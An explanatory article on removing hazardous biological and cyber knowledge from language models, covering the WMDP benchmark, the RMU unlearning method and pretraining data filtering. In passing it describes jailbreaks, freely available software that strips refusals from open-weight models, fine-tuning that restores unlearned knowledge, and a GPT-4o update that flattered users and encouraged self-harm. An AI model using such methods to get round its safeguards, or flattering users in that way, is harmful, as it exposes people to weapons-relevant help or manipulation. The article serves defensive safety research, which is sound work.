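# Removing hazardous technical knowledge from language models, and why knowledge of people is harder to remove

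## What hazard knowledge is and how a language model acquires it

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of existing text, and in the process it learns much of what the text contains, from law to organic chemistry. Some of this knowledge is dangerous. For example, virologists publish methods for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence, and security researchers publish accounts of how they broke into software. Hazard knowledge is technical knowledge that would help someone cause mass harm, and a model that has learned it may pass it on to users.

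According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. It is less clear how much such help would matter. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the American research institute RAND, describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long pathway. An attacker still has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, so removing hazard knowledge from a model raises one of several barriers.

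Removing hazard knowledge is conceivable because most of it is in specialist literature, which someone can collect. Knowledge of people, by contrast, is what a model has learned about how humans think, decide and deceive, what they want, and how they can be influenced. The model learns this from nearly everything that anyone writes.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts hazard knowledge by level of danger. In biology, the scale runs from the schoolbook fact that mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell, through expert virology such as reverse genetics (techniques for producing a live virus from a copy of its genes), to a "cookbook for smallpox". In computer security, it runs from knowing that ransomware is a type of malware, through reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form), to being able to attack a power grid. The benchmark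 targets the middle level because Li, Pan and colleagues expect a model without this precursor knowledge to also lack the knowledge needed for a weapon, and partly because a public collection of the most dangerous material would itself help attackers. Knowledge at the middle level is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Vaccine researchers, for example, also use reverse genetics.

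### How pretraining puts knowledge into a model

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The developer assembles a corpus, which is simply a collection of documents, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text the model gives a probability to every token that might follow. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that did follow, and then adjusts the model's weights slightly so that the right token would have scored higher. The weights, also known as parameters, are the billions of numbers inside the model that determine its output; CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them for lay readers as the numbers that represent a model's knowledge. What training drives down is the average, over the whole corpus, of

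−log p(next token | the tokens before it)

If a model gives "pancreas" a probability of 0.1 in the sentence "insulin comes from the pancreas", the penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. At a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this penalty, so over many sentences on diabetes the weights move towards values that make "pancreas" likely in that position, without anyone programming in the fact.

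Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, from text that can run to trillions of tokens. Researchers using *LMEnt* (2025), a suite of tools for tracing facts from pretraining text into a model, found that a model keeps learning and forgetting individual facts as training proceeds.

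The weights that help a model produce "pancreas" also help it produce grammar, French and arithmetic, and there is no record of which document contributed what. A developer therefore cannot remove a fact learned this way by looking up an entry and deleting it. Casper and colleagues conclude that once a model has internalised knowledge, it is difficult to remove or even to modify substantially.

### Why refusal leaves the knowledge in place

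After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller body of text. They do this to turn a text predictor into an assistant and to make the assistant decline harmful requests. For the second purpose, they use refusal training, in which the model trains on examples of dangerous questions followed by refusals. In 2024, Li and colleagues called refusal training the primary safeguard against malicious use.

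Refusal training rewards a model for changing how it responds to certain requests, not for losing the knowledge needed to answer them. The model only needs to recognize those requests and refuse, so the weights that encode its knowledge of virology can stay as they were. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a passage from earlier work by Jain and colleagues on fine-tuning in general. According to that passage, fine-tuning typically adds a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath, and a little more fine-tuning can bring them back.

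People have found many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. Others alter the weights so that the model stops refusing altogether. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report, describes free software that does this. The altered models responded on topics that the originals would not discuss. The software only removed the refusals, so any knowledge the models then showed on those topics was already in their weights.

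Removing hazardous knowledge is appealing because a successful jailbreak yields little if the model never had the knowledge or has really lost it. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that trained the models in the O'Brien paper, gives an example in *Deep Ignorance*, its plain-language account of the paper. A model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is of little help in making one, even if it never refuses.

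### Open weights

The problem is most serious when the developer releases the model's weights. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can screen questions and answers, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it on private hardware, modify it and switch off any filters outside it. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

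Outsiders can study open-weight models directly, and organisations can run them without handing data to a supplier. Most of the researchers working on removal want to keep these models available. But open models trail closed ones in ability by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so downloadable models will probably soon have whatever hazard knowledge the best closed models have.

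For an open model, the measure that matters is tamper resistance, which is how much further training the model withstands before the removed knowledge returns. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make this laborious. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute similarly write in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that fine-tuning can often undo, at little cost, protections added after pretraining. They count strict filtering of the pretraining text among the most promising alternatives.

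### Filtering before training, unlearning after it

Data filtering means removing chosen documents or words from the training text before the model learns from them. The simplest tool is a blocklist, a list of terms whose presence in a document flags it for removal or review. Checking for these terms takes little computation, but a blocklist ignores context. "Pathogen", for example, appears in both hazardous papers and hospital leaflets. O'Brien and colleagues therefore describe a two-stage pipeline. A document with fewer than two listed terms stays in the training text, and a document with two or more goes to a classifier, a smaller model that scores how likely it is to belong to the unwanted category. If the score exceeds a threshold, the pipeline removes the document.

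A filter's recall is the share of unwanted documents it catches, and its precision is the share of the documents it catches that are unwanted. Suppose, with invented figures, that a corpus of one million documents contains 1,000 with hazard knowledge, and that a blocklist flags 10,000 documents, including 950 of the hazardous ones. Recall is 95%, but precision is only 9.5%. A developer who deletes everything flagged loses 9,050 harmless documents, many of them presumably good biology, and still misses 50 hazardous ones. If a classifier then reviews the 10,000 flagged documents and marks 1,500 of them for deletion, 900 of which are hazardous, precision rises to 60% and recall falls to 90%. Changing the classifier's threshold generally raises one and lowers the other. Whether it is worse to miss hazardous documents or to delete harmless ones depends on how much hazardous text a model can be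 trained on before it learns something from it.

Unlearning starts from the other end. It means changing an already trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. Researchers first proposed it for privacy and copyright, where the task is to cancel the influence of particular records. Safety asks for more, since the target is an ability, and *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) gives a reason why that is harder: a model may reconstruct a capability from what remains. The usual method needs two bodies of text. The forget set holds texts whose content the model is to lose, and the retain set holds texts whose content it is to keep. Training then works on two goals together, roughly

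total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

where the forget loss falls as the model's handling of the forget set becomes useless, the retain loss rises if its handling of the retain set drifts from the original, and α sets the balance. With only the forget loss, the quickest solution would be to wreck the model.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes the ideal result as a model that cannot show the unwanted behaviour even under attacks designed to extract it, in unfamiliar settings such as a foreign language, or after a small amount of fine-tuning.

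Filtering keeps the knowledge from forming, but only the developer can do it, and they may not discover a mistake until the end of a long, expensive training run. Unlearning works on a model that already exists. Li and colleagues favour it for closed models because, if customers restore hazard knowledge by fine-tuning through a company's service, the company can unlearn it again before serving the result.

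### Two ways to test for knowledge

Researchers mostly check whether removal has worked by testing the model's knowledge. The most common test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is close to weapons knowledge but not itself weapons knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. A score far below that would be suspicious, because consistently avoiding the correct option takes some knowledge of which one it is.

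Multiple choice has a weakness familiar to any student. The options give things away: the correct one may be the longest, or the only one that sounds like a textbook. A model can exploit this without knowing any virology. The cloze format closes off much of it by never showing the options. The researcher gives the model the question alone and measures how probable it finds each candidate answer as a continuation, taking the average

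score(answer) = (1/n) × Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

over the n tokens of the answer. The highest-scoring candidate counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n matters because a long answer multiplies together more probabilities, each below one, and would otherwise lose to a short answer for no good reason. Chance is still 25% with four candidates. Some questions do not survive the change of format ("all of the above" means nothing to a model that cannot see what is above), and O'Brien and colleagues drop those.

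### What any removal needs

Filtering happens before training and unlearning after it, but both work only if developers can gather examples of the target knowledge, recognise more of it with little effort, and delete it without damaging the abilities they want to keep.

Gathering examples of hazardous knowledge is not trivial. O'Brien and colleagues explicitly assume they have labelled examples of the knowledge they want to filter, and those labels come from experts who sorted papers into hazardous and general biology. A classifier needs both groups because it learns the boundary from the differences between them. Even a good collection can cover too few kinds of text. Theirs consists almost entirely of scientific papers, but the same knowledge might appear in a lecture transcript, a news article or an exam.

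Recognition has to be efficient because the corpus is so large. A person who spent one minute on each of 400 million documents, about the number in the O'Brien pretraining set, would need some 760 years, working nonstop. Casper and colleagues therefore list efficiency, along with precision and recall, as a requirement for filtering at this scale. Unlearning has a similar problem, because its forget set is only a sample and the training has to carry over to related knowledge outside it. Li and colleagues note that earlier methods struggled without all the relevant training data.

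Whether a model keeps its useful abilities after hazardous knowledge is removed depends on how that knowledge is connected to the rest of what the model knows. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example that a model could in principle piece together something dangerous from high-school chemistry, but removing all of high-school chemistry to prevent this would be far too broad. EleutherAI argues that developers will not widely adopt filtering unless it has minimal effect on unrelated knowledge.

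A protocol for reverse genetics is a fair example of hazard knowledge. An example of knowledge of people is the observation that someone who has agreed to a small favour finds it harder to refuse a larger one. A psychology paper may state this outright, but a model could also learn it from sales manuals, divorce memoirs, advice columns or a novel about a con man. It is useful both to fraudsters and to people who want to avoid fraud. Some AI safety researchers have argued for building systems that model humans as little as possible.

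Both kinds of knowledge differ from a propensity, which is a tendency to behave in some way, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues separate knowledge from propensities by what the behaviour requires. Explaining a laboratory method takes precise information, which they suspect comes from a small subset of the training documents, while being abusive takes hardly any. Manipulation involves both, because a model that manipulates a user has learned what sways people and has a tendency to use what it has learned.

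## The view that hazard knowledge can be removed with its literature

Specialists publish much of what they know where other specialists will look for it. A virologist who finds a better way to rebuild a virus from a copy of its genes writes a journal article. Toxicologists publish lethal doses, and many of the people who write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in software) post them in public code repositories. If a language model learns these subjects almost entirely from such documents, a developer who can find the documents can remove the knowledge, either by keeping the documents out of pretraining or by using them as the forget set for unlearning.

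In 2024 Li and colleagues turned this idea into a working method. They wrote an exam in three hazardous subjects, collected specialist writing on two of them, and used that writing to alter existing models until they scored little better than chance on the exam. Much of the later research on removing hazard knowledge uses their exam, their documents or their method.

### Four properties of a removable literature

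Virology, toxicology and exploit writing are good candidates for removal because they have specialist vocabularies, known venues and indexes, and experts who can label documents, and because they make up a small share of all text. Whether these properties are enough depends on how much they help a developer gather examples of the target knowledge, recognise more of it with little effort, and delete it without harming the model's other abilities.

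Specialist vocabulary makes a field's literature easy to recognize. Phrases such as "reverse genetics", "median lethal dose" and "firmware extraction" (copying out the software built into a device) seldom appear in recipes or match reports, and a program can search for them with very little computation per document. This works better for virology than for exploits, because virologists have names for their techniques that few other people use, whereas people who write about exploits also write about addresses, downloads and memory, as other programmers do.

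Venues and indexes make it easier to gather a field's literature, and biology is unusually well served. The US National Library of Medicine runs PubMed, which listed more than 30 million publications when *Biomedical Question Answering* (2021) surveyed the field, and PubMed Central, which held the full text of more than six million articles. PubMed entries carry headings from MeSH, a standard list of subjects. *MeSHup* (2022), a collection of labelled biomedical papers, identified 1,342,667 full-text articles in English whose headings came from human indexers. A developer who wants papers on a particular family of viruses can search by heading and find articles that a trained reader assigned to it, whatever words the articles use. Toxicology papers are in the same index. Exploit writing has conferences and public lists of known flaws, but much of it appears in blog posts and repositories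 that no librarian catalogues.

Experts help with both gathering and recognition, because a classifier learns from the documents they have labelled. A virologist can often tell whether a paragraph on growing cells describes routine laboratory work or a step towards a weapon, which most people could not. But expert time is expensive, so this only works if the classifier can learn well enough from a modest number of labels.

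Hazardous literature is a small share of pretraining text, so a developer can delete all of it and still have nearly all the text that supports the abilities they want to keep. If the roughly 400 million documents in the O'Brien pretraining set included all six million articles from PubMed Central, those articles would make up 1.5% of the documents (more by word count, since papers are longer than most web pages), and only a fraction of them would cover dangerous pathogens. But the rarer the target, the more harmless documents a filter catches for each hazardous one, so a blocklist can find nearly all the hazardous documents even though nine in ten of the documents it flags are harmless. Removing a small share of the text could also affect a larger share of what a model can do, since other subjects may draw on the same knowledge.

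### How the exam stops short of weapons knowledge

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, built WMDP with a consortium that Li and colleagues describe as over twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners. The first release had 4,157 questions. The published version has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. WMDP cost over $200,000 to develop.

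Part of the expense was preparation. The Center for AI Safety's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, a newsletter item for nontechnical readers, explains that the experts wrote threat models before they wrote any questions. A threat model describes how an attacker would proceed and where a language model could help. For biology, it runs from the idea for an attack, through designing, building and testing the agent, to its release. For computer security, it runs from reconnaissance of the target, through finding a weakness and writing an exploit for it, to breaking in and keeping control of the machine. More than 1,200 of the 1,987 computer security questions cover finding weaknesses and writing exploits. Li and colleagues concentrated on this stage because it is often the hardest part of an attack, and because people with much less skill can use an exploit once it is packaged.

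The questions test knowledge closely related to the hazardous knowledge, rather than the hazardous knowledge itself. Some cover a precursor, such as research on making known pathogens more transmissible, which comes before the design of new ones. Others cover a single component, such as the payload, trigger or means of spreading that a cyberweapon needs. In chemistry, topics such as synthesis range from harmless to very dangerous, and the questions cover material close to the sensitive part of that range. The authors mainly wrote questions about offence, because a model that had unlearned defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, would lose legitimate uses.

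At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Li and colleagues immediately dropped any question that specialists flagged as sensitive. Two additional experts then reviewed every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped check the whole set against US export controls, which restrict the release of certain technical information with military uses.

The screening removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept as a private test. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is the best evidence that removing the milder knowledge also removes the more dangerous kind, but it comes from one small model, and the private questions had the same format and came from the same project as the public ones. A WMDP score is a proxy for danger, since a model may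 know the answers but be unable to combine them into the steps that lead to a weapon.

### The documents behind the exam

Li and colleagues wanted a method that could remove a whole field of knowledge from a limited sample of it, so for unlearning they used two collections of documents instead of the exam questions. One collection covers biology and the other computer security, and each has a forget set and a retain set.

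The biology forget set consists of 24,453 PubMed papers, including those the experts used to write the questions. For the retain set, Li and colleagues sampled papers across general biology, excluding the forget set and any paper that contained keywords from the question topics. The biology collections therefore depend on expert choice and a good index, with keywords as a check.

Computer security had no such index, so Li and colleagues searched GitHub for about twenty phrases such as "binary exploitation" and "firewall bypass". They then had the language model Mixtral rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive content and kept those that scored 9 or more. The instructions reserved high scores for passages with enough technical detail for a reader to act on, so a textbook that merely discussed hacking should have scored low. The resulting forget set has around 1,000 documents, far fewer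 than the one for biology. The retain set came from searches for ordinary topics such as databases and operating systems.

Neither forget set has to contain the most dangerous material, which someone could leak or steal, as the Center for AI Safety points out.

Li and colleagues thought their chemistry exam was useful for measuring hazard knowledge, but they did not try to remove that knowledge because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities. The questions cover how an attacker might obtain materials, make and purify a compound, carry it undetected and use it. The largest category, 127 of the 408 questions, covers general knowledge about the materials and their properties, much of which a firefighter or a chemistry student would also need.

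### Pushing the model's activations off course

Their unlearning method is called RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. A language model processes text in layers. At every token, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. These numbers are called activations, and they carry whatever the layers so far have extracted from the text. RMU changes the weights so that the activations become useless on hazardous text and stay almost the same on other text. It works as follows:

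1. Make a copy of the model and freeze it, so that there is a record of how the original responds to any text.
2. Choose a layer fairly early in the model. Li and colleagues used layer 7 in two of their models and layer 15 in a third.
3. Draw a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, as long as the list of activations, and scale it to length 1. This is the vector u, and it stays fixed from then on.
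4. Run a batch of forget text through the model being altered, and measure how far its activations at the chosen layer are from c × u, where c is a number that sets how large the activations should become.
5. Run a batch of retain text through both models, and measure how far the altered model's activations are from those of the frozen copy.
6. Adjust the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce both distances, and repeat with new batches.

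In symbols, with h(t) for the altered model's activations at token t and h₀(t) for the frozen copy's:

forget loss = average over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

RMU adds the two together in the usual way, with the retain loss multiplied by the weight α.

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so each term is a squared distance. Suppose that a layer had only two activations, that u were (0.6, 0.8), and that c were 6.5, the value Li and colleagues used for Zephyr-7B. The target would be (3.9, 5.2). If the model's activations on a word in a virology paper were (1, −2), the squared distance would be 2.9² + 7.2², or about 60, and training would reduce it by pushing the activations towards the target. Now suppose that the same change to the weights moved the activations on a word of ordinary text from (1, −2) to (1.1, −2).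 The squared distance is only 0.01, but it is multiplied by α, which was 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, so it adds 12 to the total. Training therefore favours changes that strongly affect hazardous text and barely affect ordinary text.

RMU pushes the model's activations on the forget text toward a meaningless vector, rather than teaching the model to refuse or answer falsely. An earlier version pushed them in a direction associated with being a novice in the subject, but further experiments showed that the direction hardly mattered and the size did. After about 200 training steps on Yi-34B, a larger open model, activations on the forget text had grown far beyond their normal size. Li and colleagues think later layers have difficulty processing activations this large. When they asked an altered Yi-34B about engineering a virus, it produced gibberish.

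Li and colleagues had made retain sets of harmless biology and programming text, but they used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. RMU worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text, because otherwise the model relearned what it was supposed to lose.

### What the models lost

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open chat models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU, where random guessing would score 25%. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects, from law to astronomy, and the last four rows are single subjects within it.

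| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP computer security | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (no unlearning) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
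| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

In the upper half of the table, RMU looks precise. Biology scores fall by more than half, while general knowledge scores fall by one or two points. Chemistry scores hardly change, so RMU did not damage all scientific knowledge. The models also remained nearly as good at conversation. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB, which removed the most biology knowledge of the three, left the biology score at 43.8% and lowered MMLU by seven points.

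The virology results are less encouraging. The questions are ordinary exam questions on material a medical student learns, and two of the three models dropped to about chance. Computer security scores fell by 20 to 38 points. These losses are hard to see in the overall average because virology and computer security are only two of its 57 subjects. Li and colleagues concede that RMU removes too much, and they attribute this to the retain set. Its Wikipedia articles give the model examples of general text, but few examples of the harmless virology it should keep.

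They recommended that later researchers use the subject-specific retain sets instead. However, according to *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), unlearning with the original WMDP collections is difficult, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. The 2025 study instead used questions and answers that another language model wrote from the documents.

Li and colleagues also tried RMU on physics, law and economics, using openly licensed textbooks as the forget sets. They picked these subjects because they seemed fairly separate from the rest of MMLU. Accuracy in economics fell from 60.2% to 27.3%, while econometrics, which they wanted to keep, only fell from 45.6% to 41.2%. Law fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but jurisprudence also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Unlearning physics lowered accuracy in mathematics by about five points. All three subjects have their own vocabulary,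 textbooks and experts, so those properties can't explain the difference. It seems to depend on how much the subject overlaps with its nearest neighbour, which a developer may not know until after the unlearning.

Li and colleagues judge that biology is a better candidate for removal than computer security. Some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, is mainly useful for attack, and a model could lose it with little harm to vaccine research. Most knowledge of computer security serves defenders as well as attackers. For cases like this, they propose offering the altered model to the public and the original to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

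### Thirty documents instead of thousands

The biology forget set has more than 24,000 documents, but Li and colleagues used only the first 600 for RMU. The later *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) used 800 chunks of 512 tokens, or about 410,000 tokens. This is tiny next to the trillions of tokens on which developers pretrain large models.

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, tested how much further the set could shrink. They ran RMU on Zephyr-7B with random samples of 60, 30 and 6 of the 600 documents (10%, 5% and 1%). Accuracy on the biology questions fell from about 65% to 31% with all 600 documents and to 28% with 30. The MMLU score with 30 documents was less than one point lower than with the full set. In computer security, unlearning with either 600 or 30 documents brought the score to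 between 26% and 27%.

The smaller samples needed more passes. RMU normally goes through the forget set once, but Pal and colleagues went through the 30 documents 20 times and the 6 documents 100 times. Both come to 600 documents' worth of training, so the amount of training stayed the same while the variety of the text shrank, which turned out to matter little. Choosing documents by more sophisticated criteria, such as how well the model had memorised them, gave no consistent advantage over choosing at random. NPO, a different unlearning method that trains the model to make the forget text less probable than the original model did, also worked with about 5% of the forget set.

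They then had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity in the sampled documents, deleted all the other words, and ran the unlearning on what remained. These lists of keywords produced most of the effect.

This result helps developers with few experts, because any laboratory can gather a sample of thirty papers and doesn't have to choose them carefully. It also shows that RMU cannot be deleting the answers one at a time, because six documents cannot contain the answers to 1,273 questions that range from viral vectors to the history of bioterrorism.

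The loss function suggests that the model learns to recognize hazardous-looking text without necessarily losing the facts in it. Every token of forget text has the same target, c × u, whatever the text says, so the model can reach a low loss by distinguishing text that resembles the forget set from text that resembles Wikipedia, and derailing on the former. It can learn a distinction this coarse from a few documents, relying largely on keywords. This would also explain the damage to virology, since an exam question on the common cold uses many of the same words as a paper on a dangerous virus.

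The forget set also contains ordinary medicine. Pal and colleagues print one passage about the bacteria that doctors find most often in urine samples and another about using harmless viruses to deliver vaccines. When they gave the altered models these passages to continue, the models produced strings of symbols and stray words.

Pal and colleagues think the documents in the forget set are so similar that most are redundant, and that the effect might shrink a great deal if they were independent. They suggest that either the WMDP task is surprisingly easy or researchers score it too leniently. They also found that models unlearned with small samples could regain the lost knowledge faster during later fine-tuning, so the other documents still have some use.

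### When the exam and the documents don't match

The computer security questions provide a separate check on what RMU removes. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the exam the forget documents could have taught by searching the corresponding forget set for the longer words in each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions, which is unsurprising because the biology set includes the papers behind the questions, but for only 46.1% of the computer security questions.

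Even this figure is too high. Hu and colleagues looked at five of the computer security matches and found that only one involved shared knowledge, the syntax of a hacking tool. The others were coincidences. In one, the matching word was "address", which meant a location in memory in the question and a network card's identifier in the document. Another question gave a short program and asked for its output, which requires working through the code and can't be looked up in any document. Hu and colleagues estimate that the forget set could have taught the answers to about 10% to 15% of the computer security questions. This estimate rests on only five examples, and one more real match among them would have doubled it, but the gap between the two subjects is wide enough that it would remain even if the estimate were far off.

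Hu and colleagues also tested their own unlearning method, which is much narrower than RMU. Within each document, it targets only the tokens that the model found hardest to predict, because these tend to be names, dates and technical terms. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes a related approach, which hides the noun phrases in the WMDP passages to find out which later tokens depend on them. When Hu and colleagues applied their method to the computer security documents, the exam score fell by only three to five points, compared with almost 16 for RMU on the same model. They conclude that RMU gets its larger reductions by disrupting the whole subject, including knowledge the documents never taught.

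Li and colleagues designed RMU to have an effect beyond the sample, which suits someone who wants a model to be of no use to a hacker. It is a drawback for someone who wants the model to lose only the contents of a particular literature.

The knowledge may also not be gone at all. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), researchers redirected the activations of Zephyr-7B while it was running, without changing its weights. Its score on the computer security questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, and its MMLU score fell by less than a point. A model can therefore score near chance while its weights still encode the knowledge. Li and colleagues had raised a similar possibility about RMU, which changes only three layers and so may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. They found that simple classifiers trained on the altered models' activations could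 recover the right answers only slightly more often than chance, which is some evidence that RMU removes knowledge. However, further training on the computer security forget set restored the lost score. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) argues more generally that low WMDP accuracy is not sufficient evidence of selective forgetting.

### Doing without the experts

If a handful of documents is enough, a developer may not need real ones. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) used a language model to write textbook-style passages on biosecurity and computer security, which then served as forget sets. The generated passages worked better than two simpler substitutes, one of which was a list of facts a model produced from a keyword. They came close to the expert-chosen WMDP documents and in some cases surpassed them.

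The approach is less dependable than this suggests. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) reports a test of generated textbooks with three unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. One method cut the biology score from 71.1% to 33.0% and the computer security score from 47.2% to 27.2%, but also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 45.0%. The other two did less damage to general knowledge but left the biology score at around 60%. None matched RMU's 2024 results with real papers on Zephyr-7B, though the comparison is rough because the models differ.

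RMU still compares well with newer methods. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), the best new combination scored 0.674 on a measure that balances forgetting computer security against keeping general knowledge, while the published RMU model scored 0.677. However, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports a method that beats RMU on both biology and computer security in two small models, with slightly higher MMLU scores.

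The case for removing hazard knowledge with its literature is stronger on gathering and recognising the target than on preserving the model's other knowledge. Biology has an indexed literature, a distinctive vocabulary and experts, and a developer who uses them can pick out the subject with very little text. Exploit writing has no such index and shares much of its vocabulary with ordinary programming, and the documents that Li and colleagues collected for it match the exam poorly. In both subjects, removal did the most damage to knowledge of the most closely related harmless topics.

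The redundancy that makes unlearning easy may also make filtering less effective. If thirty papers can stand in for 24,453, the papers repeat one another a good deal. A filter that caught 95% of them would still let more than 1,200 through, perhaps enough for a model to learn much of the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, who trained their filter on the WMDP biology papers, had to pretrain models from scratch to find out how much the models still learned.

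## Does a model trained without the literature lack the knowledge?

A model that was never trained on the hazardous literature should not have the knowledge, whereas an unlearned model may still have it in its weights. To check this, researchers have to pretrain two models on nearly the same text, one with the hazardous documents and one without, and compare them. Pretraining is expensive, so the models in these experiments are small by commercial standards. O'Brien and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion parameters for *Deep Ignorance*, which they released in August 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

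### Building the filter

O'Brien and colleagues built the blocklist from the biology papers in the WMDP forget set. They had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B go through 15,231 of the papers and list scientific keywords that seldom appear in general text, then check whether each keyword, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They also compared how often each term occurred in the hazardous papers and in general biology papers, and kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in the hazardous papers. This left 6,178 terms. Some are specific to dangerous viruses, such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola. Others, such as "memory B cells" and "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories use to copy DNA, are used throughout medicine and biology.

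The classifier is a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small model that scores text but does not write it, fine-tuned on 198,184 documents, about a third of them hazardous. To vary the kinds of text, the training set includes hazardous papers that a language model rewrote as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. It also includes web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B. The filter deletes a document if the classifier gives any passage in it a probability above 1.05% of being hazardous.

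O'Brien and colleagues trained a baseline model on 500 billion tokens of web text, in about 410 million documents, and then on another 50 billion tokens in a stage called annealing. Half of the annealing text came from the web, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and examples of instructions with answers. They compared the baseline mainly with two filtered models.

One model's training data went through the "strong filter", which uses no classifier and deletes every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treats the pretraining text the same way, so the blocklist alone filtered the first 500 billion tokens for both models. For the annealing data, the weak filter sends flagged documents to a classifier, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

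Building the two-stage filter and running it over all the text took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the roughly 3.14 × 10²² needed for one training run. Less than a third of the filter's operations were for scanning the text. The rest were for building the filter, which a developer does only once, so the percentage should fall for larger models. Filtering used relatively more machine time, occupying 80 Nvidia H100 processors for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 processor-hours, against about 15,600 for training a model. Presumably the processors spent much of the filtering run waiting for text.

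### Why most of the discarded documents are harmless

On a test set of 30,330 documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones, and 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. But more than a third of the documents in that set were hazardous, a far larger share than on the web. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the pretraining text, because that would have required labeling a great many documents, but they think their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

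Some arithmetic shows how high. Take 100 million web documents and suppose, as a hypothetical figure, that 0.1% of them (100,000) contain the target knowledge. The blocklist flags 8.42 million documents. If it catches 98% of the targets, as it did on the test set, it removes 98,000 of them and misses 2,000. The other 8,322,000 documents it removes are harmless. In general,

precision = (share of documents that are targets × recall) / share of documents flagged

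which here is 0.001 × 0.98 / 0.0842, or about 1.2%. Nearly 99 of every 100 discarded documents are harmless.

The conclusion would hold even if the hypothetical share were badly wrong. If 1% of web documents were targets, fewer than 12% of the discarded documents would be targets. For half of the discarded documents to be targets, about 4.3% of all web documents, or one in 23, would have to contain specialist knowledge of dangerous biology.

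A classifier still removes many harmless documents. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with the classifier's threshold raised to 0.5, which reduced the share of pretraining documents removed to 0.94%. In the example, that would be 940,000 documents. Even if they included all 100,000 targets, almost nine in ten would be harmless.

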